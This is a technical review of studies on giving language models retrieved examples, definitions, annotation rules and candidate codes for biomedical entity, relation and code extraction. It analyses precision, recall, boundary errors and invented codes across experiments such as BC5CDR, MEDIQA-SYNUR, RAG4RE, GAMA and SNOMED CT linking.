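A better explanation for BC5CDR is that similar examples correct how many items the model extracts. With random examples, GPT-4 output 120 items for every 100 in the gold annotation. Similar examples reduced this to 104, with almost no change in the number of correct items. Results from Llama 3 help check this explanation, because the search does not depend on the model and so gave it the same 20 examples. With random examples, Llama 3 already output about 100 items per 100 gold items. Choosing examples with TF-IDF raised its recall from 75.58 to 82.47 and slightly lowered its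 precision, from 75.42 to 74.64. So whether similar examples improve precision or recall depends on how much the model extracts with random examples, as well as on the dataset.

This explanation fails for Med-Mentions, where GPT-4 was already producing twice as many items as the annotators and similar examples made it produce more. The density of the annotation may be the reason. According to Ge and colleagues' dataset statistics, Med-Mentions has roughly one entity for every four tokens, against one for every 12 in BC5CDR, and all its entities share one label. In text annotated this densely, a model that marks more phrases will match more gold items almost regardless of how well it chooses them. The similar examples seem to have made GPT-4 mark more phrases without making it better at choosing those the annotators would accept. For every 100 gold items, TF-IDF added about 17 correct items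 and 41 false positives, so 29% of the extra output was correct, nearly the same as the 28% before.

On NCBI Disease and MIMIC III, precision and recall both rose while the amount of output hardly changed. The added examples must mostly have turned wrong items into right ones, for instance by correcting labels or boundaries. Both kinds of error lower both scores, so telling them apart would require counting each kind before and after retrieval.

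The search method also affects the balance between precision and recall. On BC5CDR with 20 examples, ColBERT raised GPT-4's precision to 82.09 but lowered its recall from 89.18 to 83.94. TF-IDF, a much older and simpler method, raised precision more and lowered recall very little. Ge and colleagues suggest that TF-IDF suits formal text with a stable vocabulary, and that SBERT does better on varied language such as forum posts. The Reddit-Impacts scores are too uncertain to confirm the claim about SBERT.

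### Where similar examples did worse than random ones

For GPT-4, similar examples beat random ones on F1 in 59 of 60 comparisons and fell short by less than a point in the other. For Llama 3, similar examples scored lower than random ones in 13 of 60 comparisons, eight of which used 20 examples in the prompt. One of those 13 involves a score that differs between the main table and the appendix. The main table gives Llama 3 an F1 of 84.79 on BC5CDR with ten DPR examples, which would be its best result on that dataset, but the precision, recall and F1 are identical to GPT-4's. The count here uses the appendix's figure of 74.72, which is slightly below the random score.

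The worst loss was on MIMIC III, where ten examples chosen by TF-IDF lowered Llama 3's F1 from 63.77 to 55.56 and its recall by 11 points. The same ten examples raised GPT-4's F1 from about 70 to 75.53, so poor matches alone can't explain the loss. Llama 3 doesn't generally do badly with similar clinical notes either, because ten examples chosen by ColBERT raised its F1 to 72.85. Some combinations of model and search method seem to hurt performance for reasons that are hard to predict, and a project would have to test its own combination against random examples to see whether it is one of them.

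Ge and colleagues also tested adding "UMLS knowledge" to the prompt without any retrieval. This lowered F1 in six of 15 combinations of model and dataset, including all three on MIMIC III. They suggest that the background information introduced noise. They added the same general paragraph to every prompt. It named the organization that maintains the UMLS and the UMLS's three components, and stated that the model understands medical terminology. It contained no medical definitions, so the result is not evidence against retrieving them.

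The result is more useful as a measure of how much scores change when a prompt includes extra text with no information about the task. The changes in F1 ranged from −4.1 to +3.8 points, which is wide enough to include some of the smaller gains from similar examples, such as the 2.9 points on Med-Mentions.

### Filling a schema of 193 nursing observations

*MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026) reports an experiment with a more recent model, GPT-5.2, in a shared task on nursing records. The texts are synthetic transcripts of nurses describing their patients, and they average about 190 words. The schema has 193 possible observations, such as oxygen saturation or mobility, and most allow only a fixed list of values. A system must output each observation that the transcript supports, with its value. The test set has 199 transcripts.

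The retrieval store was the training set of 122 transcripts with their gold observations. A program ranked these mainly by the similarity of their text to the new transcript, with smaller weights for observation names and shared words. The model then wrote a list of identifiers and values, and a program deleted any identifier not in the schema. This check removes invented observation types before scoring, so precision doesn't measure whether retrieval made them rarer.

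Karim and Uzuner also gave the model either the full schema of 193 observations or a pruned one. The pruned schema lists only the observations that seem relevant to the transcript, judged by shared words and similar meanings, plus some very common ones. They compared GPT-5.2 with Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model.

| Model and schema | Without retrieval: precision / recall | With retrieval: precision / recall | F1 | Output per 100 gold items |
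|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, full | 72.92 / 52.84 | 77.24 / 68.24 | 61.28 → 72.46 | 72 → 88 |
| Llama 4, pruned | 74.64 / 64.02 | 78.58 / 68.50 | 68.92 → 73.20 | 86 → 87 |
| GPT-5.2, full | 81.97 / 73.17 | 78.59 / 82.03 | 77.32 → 80.27 | 89 → 104 |
| GPT-5.2, pruned | 69.80 / 83.57 | 81.71 / 73.54 | 76.07 → 77.41 | 120 → 90 |

Karim and Uzuner conclude that retrieval consistently improves performance. F1 did rise in all four rows, and for Llama 4 so did precision and recall. For GPT-5.2, retrieval reduced one kind of error and increased the other in each row. With the full schema, it found nine more of every 100 gold observations but added six false ones. With the pruned schema, it removed 20 false observations for every 100 gold ones but missed ten more gold observations, which contradicts their statement that retrieved examples reduce false negatives. A ward that uses the output to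 catch deteriorating patients would probably prefer the pruned schema without retrieval, although it has the lowest F1 of the four GPT-5.2 settings.

The last column suggests why the direction reversed. GPT-5.2 extracted too little with the full schema and too much with the pruned one, which Karim and Uzuner compare to a checklist that invites the model to tick every box. In both cases, retrieval moved the amount of output towards the gold level and somewhat past it. This makes sense because each retrieved transcript includes its complete list of gold observations, which shows how much a nurse would normally record. The same correction appeared on BC5CDR.

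The pruned comparison does not isolate the effect of the added examples, because retrieval also changed the list of choices. When retrieval was on, the program added the observations from the retrieved examples to the pruned schema, then trimmed the list to a target size. If trimming removed some correct observations, it would have caused part of the fall in recall.

There was also no control with randomly chosen examples. The best GPT-5.2 setting used 30 examples, a quarter of the training set, so 30 random transcripts would have included several of the same ones. They would also have shown the output format and the usual number of observations. Llama 4's 11-point gain with the full schema may be due more to having examples at all than to having similar ones.

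#### What the remaining errors were

The best system used GPT-5.2, the full schema, retrieval and a second pass in which the model checked its own output. The second pass added less than 0.1 points to F1. On the test set, this system had 2,236 correct items, 608 false positives and 485 false negatives, which break down as follows:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Observation absent from the gold annotation for that transcript | 498 |
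| Right observation with the wrong value, counted as a false positive | 110 |
| Gold observation missing from the output | 382 |
| Gold observation output with the wrong value, counted as a false negative | 103 |

Many of these errors are about notation. Some identifiers have a leading zero in the gold annotation, such as "03", where the system wrote "3", and the scoring program treated them as different observations. This affected 159 of the false positives and 147 of the false negatives. If the system had in fact extracted all 147 of those missing observations correctly, F1 would be 85.6 instead of 80.36. That is an upper limit, since some may have had other errors, but the formatting mismatch may still have lowered this system's F1 by more than retrieval raised it. The mismatch presumably affected the other settings too, so it distorts the scores more than the comparisons between them.

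Other false positives come from observations that the annotators seldom used. "Secondary diagnosis" appears three times in the gold annotation, but the system wrongly output it 61 times. "Patient identification" also appears three times and accounts for 26 false positives. Karim and Uzuner describe such items as plausible given the transcript, so most are probably not hallucinations. GPT-5.2 evidently did not learn from the examples to leave them out. Examples show what annotators marked, but a model has to infer from missing labels what they chose to skip, and 30 short transcripts may give it few chances to do so.

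Strict matching also lowered scores in the free-text fields. "Pain description" occurs 12 times in the gold annotation, and the system often filled it in, but never with exactly the same words.

### Relation extraction and the "no relation" label

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation-based Relation Extraction* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2024) reports an early and much weaker test. Its system, RAG4RE, gives a model a sentence with two marked entities and asks for the relation between them. It adds the most similar sentence from the training set, but not the entities and relation annotated in it. The paper compares results with and without the added sentence.

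On TACRED, a dataset with 42 relation labels such as a person's employer or city of birth, F1 rose with retrieval for all four models. Flan T5 XL went from 84.7 to 86.6, and Llama 2-7B from 2.38 to 65.59. On SemEval, whose 19 labels include more abstract relations such as cause and effect, F1 fell for three of the four models, and the highest score with retrieval was 23.41. Efeoglu and Paschke attributed the difference to SemEval's labels, which require logical inference.

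Figures in the later journal version point to another reason. In TACRED, 12,184 of the 15,509 test pairs have the label "no_relation". With retrieval, Flan T5 XL gave that answer 12,811 times. Efeoglu and Paschke count 1,990 of these as false positives, which leaves 10,821 correct. Dividing 10,821 by 12,811 gives the published precision, 84.5%, and dividing it by 12,184 gives the published recall, 88.8%. The headline scores therefore measure only how well the model recognizes pairs with no relation. Scored the same way, a program that always answered "no_relation" would have an F1 of 88.0, higher than any model in the experiment.

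RAG4RE appears to have made Flan T5 XL worse at finding relations in TACRED, though its F1 went up. The test set contains 3,325 real relations, and the scoring counts a "false positive" each time the model labels one of them "no relation". Flan T5 XL made this error on 956 of them (29%) without the retrieved sentence and on 1,990 (60%) with it. No label dominates SemEval the way "no relation" dominates TACRED, so answering "no relation" more often does not raise the score there.

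Efeoglu and Paschke also state that RAG4RE mitigates hallucination, citing a fall in total false predictions. Relation types that are not on the list are closer to invented codes, and Mistral-7B still produced 5,299 of these on TACRED with retrieval. They give no matching count without retrieval, so retrieval's effect on invention remains unknown.

Another test included the label and entities of the similar sentence, making it an annotated example. On SemEval, Flan T5 XXL then reached an F1 of 38.60, compared with 13.52 without any added sentence and 16.29 with the unlabelled one, so most of its gain came from the label and entities. The smaller Flan T5 XL barely improved, from 15.37 to 16.44.

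### Copying the label of a similar sentence

Including an example's annotations creates a different problem when its text is nearly identical to the input. In *MMRAG*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared random and similar examples on three biomedical datasets with Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B, using three embedding methods and prompts with one, five or ten examples. They also fine-tuned both models, so the models had already been trained on the task before they were tested.

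On DDI, which involves labeling the interaction between two drugs, similar examples outperformed random ones in all 18 comparisons. The best result was an F1 of 96.7, against about 70 for random examples. Random examples did better in 17 of 18 comparisons on BC2GM, a dataset of gene and protein names, and in all 18 on a health advice dataset, which tests classification rather than extraction. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that retrieval significantly improves information extraction, and they report only the DDI gain in their abstract.

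On BC2GM, similar examples lowered recall much more than precision. Llama 2 had a precision of 93.2 and a recall of 90.3 with ten random examples, compared with 91.3 and 72.0 with ten similar examples selected using the embedding method BGE-Large. Fine-tuning probably explains part of the drop. A model that has learned the annotators' conventions in training has little left to learn from a similar sentence, and near-identical sentences may show it too narrow a range of names.

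The success on DDI depended heavily on the search method. With ten examples, Llama 2 scored 96.7 with Contriever, 82.6 with MedCPT (which is optimized for medical text) and 80.3 with BGE-Large. With a single example from Contriever, it scored 96.6.

In the same experiment, Zhan and colleagues also built prompts with four examples, using the most similar sentence from each type of interaction. Such a prompt should still include the most similar sentence overall, since it is also the most similar of its own type. Yet with Contriever, Llama 2's F1 was only 69.2, no better than with random examples, so adding three sentences with other labels had eliminated the gain.

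This result is consistent with the model copying the label of the retrieved sentence. The model has an obvious label to copy when it sees one example, but not when it sees one of each type. Texts about drug interactions often reuse stock sentences, so the search may have found near-copies of the test sentences with the correct answers attached. Copying would work on future texts that repeat the same sentences, but not on new wording. Rerunning the test after removing near-copies from the training set would show how much of the gain remains.

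A control with random examples can show that similar examples help, but it cannot show whether the gain comes from a general understanding of the annotators' conventions or from copied answers.

### Retrieved extraction rules for product datasheets

The newest of these experiments suggests that the content of an example can matter more than its similarity. In *AAS-RAIL*, Groß and Heidrich (2026) studied how to fill in Asset Administration Shells, standardized digital records of industrial products, with properties such as rated voltage from the manufacturer's PDF datasheet. Manufacturers name and format the same property differently, so a model needs information about each company's conventions.

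Their system stores 40 datasheets with their finished records. An LLM reads each pair in advance and writes an "extraction helper" for every property. The helper contains quoted evidence from the datasheet, instructions for finding and formatting the value, and warnings about similar values that the model might confuse with it. It is therefore part annotated example and part annotation rule. For each property in a new datasheet, the program retrieves one helper, preferring one from the same company, then one from the same class of product, then one from a similar datasheet.

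Groß and Heidrich tested nine models on 200 datasheets from four manufacturers. The baseline prompt already contained a fixed set of examples. Adding the helpers raised average accuracy, the share of properties with the right value, from 51.8% to 71.7%. Every model improved, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 57.3% to 76.8%. Across all models, 22.4% of the values changed from wrong to right and 2.0% from right to wrong.

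They then took the system apart, using Qwen-3.6 35B:

| Added to the fixed examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.2 |
| Values from similar products, without the rules | 62.6 |
| Helpers chosen at random | 70.1 |
| Helpers chosen by similarity | 73.8 |

Choosing examples at random, without regard to company, product class or datasheet, lowered the score by only 3.7 points and kept 84% of the gain. Removing the rules from the examples and keeping only the values lowered it by 11.2 points. If the same held elsewhere, a project would benefit more from improving the content of its examples than from improving the search for them.

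The random selection was not fully random, though, because the program still chose among helpers for properties with the same name. Companies use different names for the same property (one writes "ArticleNumber" where another writes "OrderCode"), so a matching name will often mean a matching company. The name match already achieves much of what a search would, so the 3.7 points are best read as the value of the additional ranking. The figure is also a single result without a confidence interval, a limitation that Groß and Heidrich acknowledge for their results in general.

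Higher accuracy here also does not mean that the model invents fewer values. The system requires exactly one value for every property, so precision and recall are not separate measures. In a deliberately lenient text search, Groß and Heidrich found the correct value in the datasheet for only 56.2% of properties, yet the best model, Gemini-3.5 Flash, filled in 79.3% correctly. Some of the difference must come from legitimate steps such as converting units or inferring a value from the description, but some may come from values that the model copied from a related product through the helper. Such a value counts as correct if the two products share it, even though nothing in the datasheet supports it.

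## Boundary errors and experiments with definitions and annotation rules

Entity recognition is a harder test of written rules than filling in datasheets, because many of its errors involve only one or two words at the start or end of a name.

### How common boundary errors are

In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, Lv, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models on Chinese and English biomedical text and sorted the models' wrong entities into four classes. The table illustrates each class with the kidney sentence, where the gold entity is the disease "acute renal failure". The counts are for their best model, GLM4-9B-Chat, on CMeEE-V2, a dataset of Chinese medical text with nine entity types.

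| Class | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | "acute renal failure" as a symptom | 84 |
| Wrong boundary | "renal failure" as a disease | 252 |
| Wrong type and boundary | "renal failure" as a symptom | 166 |
| Spurious | text that overlaps no gold entity | 139 |

The boundary was wrong in 418 of the 641 errors (65.2%). The 641 errors exclude entities that the model missed entirely, so boundary errors would be a smaller share of all errors. CMeEE-V2 also contains nested entities (one name inside another), which give a wrong span more gold entities to overlap with. Lv and colleagues write in their methods section that most boundary errors deviate by at most two tokens, but in their detailed results about half do.

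Boundary errors make up a smaller share of errors in studies that do count missed entities. Xi, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition*, gave GPT-4o similar annotated examples and tested it on articles about rare diseases. About 40% of its errors were boundary errors, both for the names of rare diseases and for signs (objective evidence of illness). Outside medicine, *VotIE* (2026) reports that 206 of Gemini's 601 errors on meeting minutes (34%) were boundary errors. A much smaller model trained for the task had a similar share, 37%, but made only 46 boundary errors.

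The share of boundary errors also depends on the prompt. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) used two open-weight LLMs and several prompting methods to label four datasets. Entities with the right type but the wrong boundary made up between 7.9% and 33.9% of the errors. For one model, gpt-oss-120b, the share on the same news articles was 8.0% with a basic prompt and 28.2% with one that described the schema. The share rose partly because the second prompt led to fewer errors overall, and spurious entities made up a much smaller share of them.

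### Why a general definition cannot settle a boundary

Annotators choose whether to mark "acute renal failure" or only "renal failure" as the disease name. One project may annotate the fullest phrase in the text, while another annotates only the core name and records severity elsewhere. A medical dictionary might define acute renal failure as a sudden loss of kidney function, but this is true under either choice, so retrieving more such definitions doesn't help a model place the boundary. An annotated example that includes "acute" in the entity does help, as does a rule such as "include words for onset and severity", provided that the annotators followed it.

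Descriptive words like "acute" often cause boundary errors. These errors were the most common failure in *Just Pass Twice* (2026), which presents a method for recognizing entities without training examples, and they often came from descriptive words next to the name.

General knowledge can even lead a model to the wrong label. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) gives an example involving an entity's type. The guidelines for CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news articles, put adjectives derived from names, such as "Permian", under "miscellaneous". A fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B labelled "Permian" a location, presumably because it had learned that Permian is a region. An encyclopedia entry about the region would probably have made the model more confident in the wrong label.

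The annotators' own guidelines are a more promising source, but they leave a lot out. *Universal NER v2* (2026) gave LLMs the same guidelines as the human annotators, without trying to optimize the prompt. On one set of English sentences, GPT marked 1,262 entities, compared with 682 marked by people. On the Hebrew and Korean versions, all three models tested marked 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) suggests that this is partly because new annotators also learn from feedback during training, much of which never gets written into the guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a way to add it. An LLM annotates some texts, a program compares the result with the gold annotation by strict matching, and the disagreements are used to revise the guidelines for the next round.

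### Looking up definitions of the terms in a text

The most thorough test of retrieved definitions used models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *On-the-fly Definition Augmentation of LLMs for Biomedical NER*, Munnangi, Feldman and colleagues (2024) first asked a model to extract entities. A separate program then looked up UMLS definitions for every biomedical term it recognized in the text. The researchers gave the model these definitions in a second prompt and asked it to revise its answer by adding, removing or relabeling entities.

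With definitions, GPT-4's F1 rose on all six datasets, by 2.0 to 6.2 points. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained almost nothing on average when they received all the definitions at once, but gained 5.5 and 4.1 points, respectively, when they received one at a time, which takes many more calls. When GPT-4 revised its entities one at a time without definitions, F1 fell on four of the six datasets, so revision alone does not explain the gains.

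Munnangi and colleagues ran further controls on two datasets per model. CHIA, the only dataset not introduced earlier, consists of eligibility criteria for clinical trials. The table shows F1 scores.

| Added to the second prompt | BC5CDR (GPT-4) | NCBI Disease (GPT-4) | Med-Mentions (Llama 2) | CHIA (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second prompt | 70.92 | 54.67 | 25.98 | 4.24 |
| Names of the terms only | 68.14 | 47.29 | 28.92 | 7.48 |
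| Definitions written by GPT-4 | 69.24 | 54.83 | 25.29 | 7.32 |
| Definitions from Wikidata | 72.9 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 9.53 |
| Definitions from the UMLS | 76.19 | 60.91 | 35.56 | 9.50 |

The names alone lowered GPT-4's scores, so it was not simply copying the terms the lookup program found. But on CHIA, the names account for more than half of Llama 2's gain. The Med-Mentions results need separate caution because its annotators marked UMLS concepts, so the presence of a UMLS definition also indicates that a phrase is probably in scope.

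Other controls replaced the right definitions with less relevant ones, and the gains shrank as relevance fell. Definitions of entities from other texts still helped consistently if the entities were of the same type, such as other diseases. Munnangi and colleagues are unsure why. Definitions of a few diseases may give the model a rough idea of what qualifies as a disease in the dataset, much as annotated examples would.

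Adding definitions raised GPT-4's F1 on five of the six datasets even when the prompt already contained five random examples. The equivalent scores for Llama 2 are unusable because they are identical, including the standard deviations, to those another table reports for Llama 2 with examples alone.

Munnangi and colleagues report F1 without precision or recall, but they sorted samples of errors by hand. They did this once for errors in general and once for errors that the definitions had fixed:

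| Dataset | Boundary errors among all errors (%) | Boundary errors among fixed errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| NCBI Disease | 19.4 | 5.8 |
| Med-Mentions | 38.5 | 0 |
| CHIA | 49 | 24 |

On three of the four datasets, boundary errors are much rarer among the fixed errors than in the other column, which suggests that definitions help less with boundary errors than with other kinds. This would be expected if a definition cannot settle a boundary. The samples cover only 50 texts per dataset and may come from different models, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. On BC5CDR and NCBI Disease, most of the fixed errors were extra entities that the model removed. On Med-Mentions, most were missing entities that it added. Similar annotated examples had also led to fewer extra entities on BC5CDR and fewer missing ones on Med-Mentions.

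*LLMs in Biomedical* (Monajatipoor, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method called DiRAG. The model first lists every word that might be a medical entity, and a program looks these words up in the UMLS. The model then extracts entities with the results in its prompt, instead of a general paragraph like the one Ge and colleagues used. The table gives F1 for whole entities. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper that did not use definitions. I2B2 consists of clinical notes labelled for problems, tests and treatments.

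| Model and dataset | No definitions | With definitions | 16 random examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, I2B2 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4, NCBI Disease | 55.7 | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4, BC2GM | 52.1 | 51.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5, I2B2 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-3.5, NCBI Disease | 38.2 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, BC2GM | 38.6 | 30.45 | 39.1 |

Definitions helped with diseases and clinical notes but not with the gene names in BC2GM. Monajatipoor and colleagues attribute this to the UMLS covering medicine better than genetics. They did not test irrelevant definitions as a control, and they did not report precision or recall. Random examples scored higher than definitions in all six rows, so a team with 16 labelled sentences would probably do better to start by using those as examples.

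The later experiment by Xi and colleagues found much less benefit. Their store held 6,860 disease definitions from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, and the program added the one or two closest to the input text. They compared precision, recall and F1 with and without definitions, across four entity types and four prompts with zero to four annotated examples. Only 13 of the 48 scores improved: seven for precision, three for recall and three for F1. The average gains they report, such as 0.016 for precision, cover only the scores that improved, so the overall effect could well be negative. Six of the 13 improvements were for symptoms, which have only 396 mentions in the whole corpus, and the test set is a fifth of that corpus.

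Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's training already covered most of what the definitions contained. The search method may also be part of the reason. It compared the whole input text with each definition and returned at most two, whereas Munnangi and colleagues looked up each term separately. An article that mentions five diseases would therefore get definitions for two at best, though Xi and colleagues found that adding more than two often made results worse. Their basic prompt was also stronger, since it already defined each entity type and warned against common mistakes.

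### Definitions and rules for the entity types

A prompt can also define the labels themselves, such as "disease" or "protein". In the experiments, every prompt included these short definitions, without a search. Munnangi and colleagues found that descriptions of the entity types lowered F1 in 26 of 30 comparisons. Xi and colleagues saw mixed results when they added definitions and warnings to GPT-4o's prompt. Recall for rare diseases rose from 0.463 to 0.576, and F1 from 0.614 to 0.702. For signs, recall fell from 0.362 to 0.221 with no gain in precision.

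*LIP-NER* (Li and Chen, 2025) helps explain why the same kind of text can help in one case and hurt in another. Li and Chen had GPT-4o-mini write guidelines for each entity type from three annotated examples, then tested two small models on six datasets. GENIA, one of the two biomedical datasets, labels proteins, DNA, RNA and cells.

| Model and dataset | No guidelines: precision / recall | With guidelines: precision / recall | F1 | Output per 100 gold items, before guidelines |
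|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, GENIA | 25.6 / 56.0 | 31.5 / 51.1 | 35.1 → 39.0 | 219 |
| Llama 3-8B, BC5CDR | 60.0 / 66.8 | 67.9 / 65.4 | 63.2 → 66.6 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GENIA | 46.2 / 30.7 | 47.5 / 29.2 | 36.9 → 36.2 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BC5CDR | 77.6 / 52.1 | 81.1 / 48.8 | 62.4 → 61.0 | 67 |

Precision rose and recall fell in all four rows. The guidelines that Li and Chen give for "protein" almost entirely list things to leave out, such as general biological terms and food. Such warnings suit Llama 3, which extracted too much, and hurt Qwen2.5, which already extracted too little. The effect of a rule therefore depends on the model's existing tendencies, as the effect of similar examples did. Before scoring, Li and Chen deleted any output that was not in the text, so the higher precision doesn't show that hallucination fell.

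Li and Chen proposed adding a description of what the names look like to the prompt. GPT-4o-mini used ten sample names per type to list typical endings, abbreviations, hyphens and keywords. Adding this list to a prompt with no other guidance raised F1 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 3's precision on BC5CDR rose from 60.0 to 73.5, and its recall from 66.8 to 68.1. A description of typical word forms could plausibly improve boundaries, but Li and Chen did not count boundary errors.

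### GAMA: rules checked against the training data

The most recent system tries to recover the annotators' conventions from their work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, call it GAMA. It uses one LLM in several roles:

1. Write rules. For each training sentence and its gold annotation, the LLM proposes rules about boundaries, types and what to mark.
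2. Check them. The LLM applies each rule to training sentences. A sentence supports the rule if the output contains at least one gold entity with the right boundary and type.
3. Select. GAMA discards rules with no support, ranks the rest by the number of supporting sentences and keeps the top ten for each entity type.
4. Plan. Given a new sentence and the rules, the LLM proposes entities, each with a type, a reason and a confidence score. Only those with a score of at least 0.9 go forward.
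5. Write the output. The LLM turns each proposal into a small code object that holds the entity's text and type.
6. Check the spans. GAMA tests whether the text appears in the sentence, whether the type is on the list and whether the format is valid. The LLM gets up to three attempts to correct a failure.

GAMA uses the same annotation rules for every sentence in a dataset and does not retrieve rules for each input, so it tests the rules but not their retrieval.

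Li and colleagues compared GAMA with three earlier LLM methods, using two recent models. The table shows F1.

| Model and dataset | Best earlier method | GAMA | GAMA without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, NCBI Disease | 70.54 | 77.69 | 75.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, BC2GM | 56.18 | 62.30 | 60.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GENIA | 67.98 | 65.86 | 63.28 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, NCBI Disease | 82.30 | 82.34 | 79.12 |
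| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, BC2GM | 69.97 | 67.07 | 63.89 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GENIA | 69.90 | 70.06 | 68.54 |

GAMA had the highest score in four of the six rows, but its two leads with Gemini, of 0.04 and 0.16 points, were effectively ties. Removing the rules lowered F1 in every row, by 1.52 to 3.22 points. This comparison is better evidence for the rules because the rest of the system stayed the same. With DeepSeek on NCBI Disease and BC2GM, GAMA beat the earlier methods by four to five points even without rules, so most of its lead there came from other parts of the system.

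When Li and colleagues kept the rules but skipped the check in step 2, F1 fell by 0.87 to 2.65 points. With DeepSeek on NCBI Disease and GENIA, unchecked rules did slightly worse than no rules. The check counts the gold entities in a rule's output but ignores false positives, so a rule such as "label every abbreviation" could score well. If each of the 5,432 training sentences in NCBI Disease yielded one rule, testing every rule on every sentence would take about 30 million model calls. Li and colleagues presumably used a sample, though they do not describe one.

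The GAMA paper lists boundary errors and hallucinated mentions among the problems the method addresses, but it reports only F1, without precision, recall or a count of either error. NCBI Disease and BC2GM have one label each, so type errors cannot occur there. The rules must have reduced some mix of boundary errors, missing entities and extra ones, but F1 doesn't distinguish them. It is therefore still unproved that induced rules teach a model the annotators' boundaries. Step 6 doesn't help with boundaries, because "renal failure" appears in the kidney sentence and so passes the check. The check would reject "nephrotoxicity", which isn't in the sentence, so it should stop most invented text.

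### Filtering entities without outside knowledge

Lv and colleagues addressed boundary errors with a trained filter that uses no definitions, rules or search. They used gold entities from the training set as correct samples and made incorrect ones by moving an entity's start or end by one or two tokens, or by changing its type. A second copy of GLM4, trained on 10,000 such samples, then checked each entity that the first model had output and deleted those it classified as incorrect.

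| Dataset | Before filtering: precision / recall | After filtering: precision / recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMeEE-V2 | 73.66 / 78.81 | 75.86 / 78.73 | 76.15 → 77.26 |
| GENIA | 81.96 / 77.41 | 84.56 / 77.28 | 79.62 → 80.76 |

Judging from the published figures, the filter deleted about 71 wrong entities and only two correct ones on CMeEE-V2. It raised the score by about 1.1 points, less than GAMA's rules did, but it was applied to a much stronger model. On GENIA, the fine-tuned GLM4 scored nearly ten points higher than GAMA with Gemini even before filtering. Both methods need the full labelled training set, and a team that has one may get better results by fine-tuning a small model than by extracting rules for a large one.

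The way the model marked entity boundaries also affected F1 more than the filter did. Lv and colleagues first had GLM4 give the start and end of each entity as numbers in JSON, which produced an F1 of 73.92 on CMeEE-V2 and 76.59 on GENIA. When GLM4 instead copied the sentence and put square brackets around each entity, F1 rose to 76.15 and 79.62, the scores shown in the table.

The filter can delete an entity with a wrong boundary but cannot correct the boundary. It reduced errors with the right type and wrong boundary from 252 to 218, so the user lost 34 near misses without getting corrected entities in their place. Each deletion is an improvement under strict matching but would be a loss under overlap matching.

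## Experiments that retrieve valid codes or names to choose from

A program can check an extracted phrase against the source text, as GAMA does, but it can check a code only against the code list. Retrieval puts the relevant part of that list in the prompt, so the model can choose a code instead of recalling one.

### What a candidate list can prevent

In the usual three-step design, the model extracts a phrase, a search fetches the codes with the most similar names, and the model picks one. For "acute renal failure", the candidates from ICD-10 might include:

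- N17.9, acute renal failure, unspecified
- N19, unspecified kidney failure
- N99.0, postprocedural renal failure
- O90.4, postpartum acute renal failure

All four codes exist, so a model that picks one of them cannot invent a code. Only a program can guarantee that the model picks from the list, for example by rejecting every code outside it. A model that is only told to use the list can still miscopy a code or ignore the candidates.

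A program can rule out invented codes without retrieval by deleting every code that is missing from the current release, and a formal grammar can do so by restricting the model's output to valid names. Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024), in *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a grammar can ensure that a name exists but doesn't help the model choose the right one. The case for retrieval therefore depends on whether it also increases the number of correct codes.

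Other errors pass all of these checks. The model might choose N19, a real code that is less specific than the note. It might also assign N17.9, the correct code for acute renal failure, when only the patient's father had the condition. And if the search misses the right code, the model can't choose it, so the search limits recall.

### Linking discharge summaries to SNOMED CT

The study by Born and colleagues is the most direct test with recent models. Its test set has 68 discharge summaries with 24,087 gold links to SNOMED CT concepts. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in four settings:

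- Supplied phrases: the model receives the gold phrases and only has to code them.
- Character positions: the model finds the phrases, gives their start and end as character counts, and codes them.
- Quoted phrases: the model finds the phrases, quotes each one, says which occurrence it means, and codes it.
- Retrieval: the model quotes phrases without coding them, then chooses from five candidates for each.

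The character-position setting is a poor test of coding because the models were bad at counting characters. The results with supplied phrases best show what the models know without retrieval. The table divides the models' output using the published accuracy and invention rates.

| Model, supplied phrases | Right code (%) | Real but wrong code (%) | Invented code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 13.6 |
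| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8 | 55.9 | 14.3 |

There were two to four times as many wrong codes as invented ones. If a program deleted every invented code, only 52% of Claude Opus's remaining codes and 35% of GPT-5.2's would be right. The paper's headline figure of 20% to 55% invalid codes is higher because it counts each distinct code once.

Some of the real codes were also unsuitable. Without retrieval, between 3.6% and 4.7% of distinct codes had been retired from SNOMED CT. Others came from extensions that organizations such as the UK's National Health Service and the US company Kaiser Permanente maintain for their own use. The models also made up about a dozen extensions.

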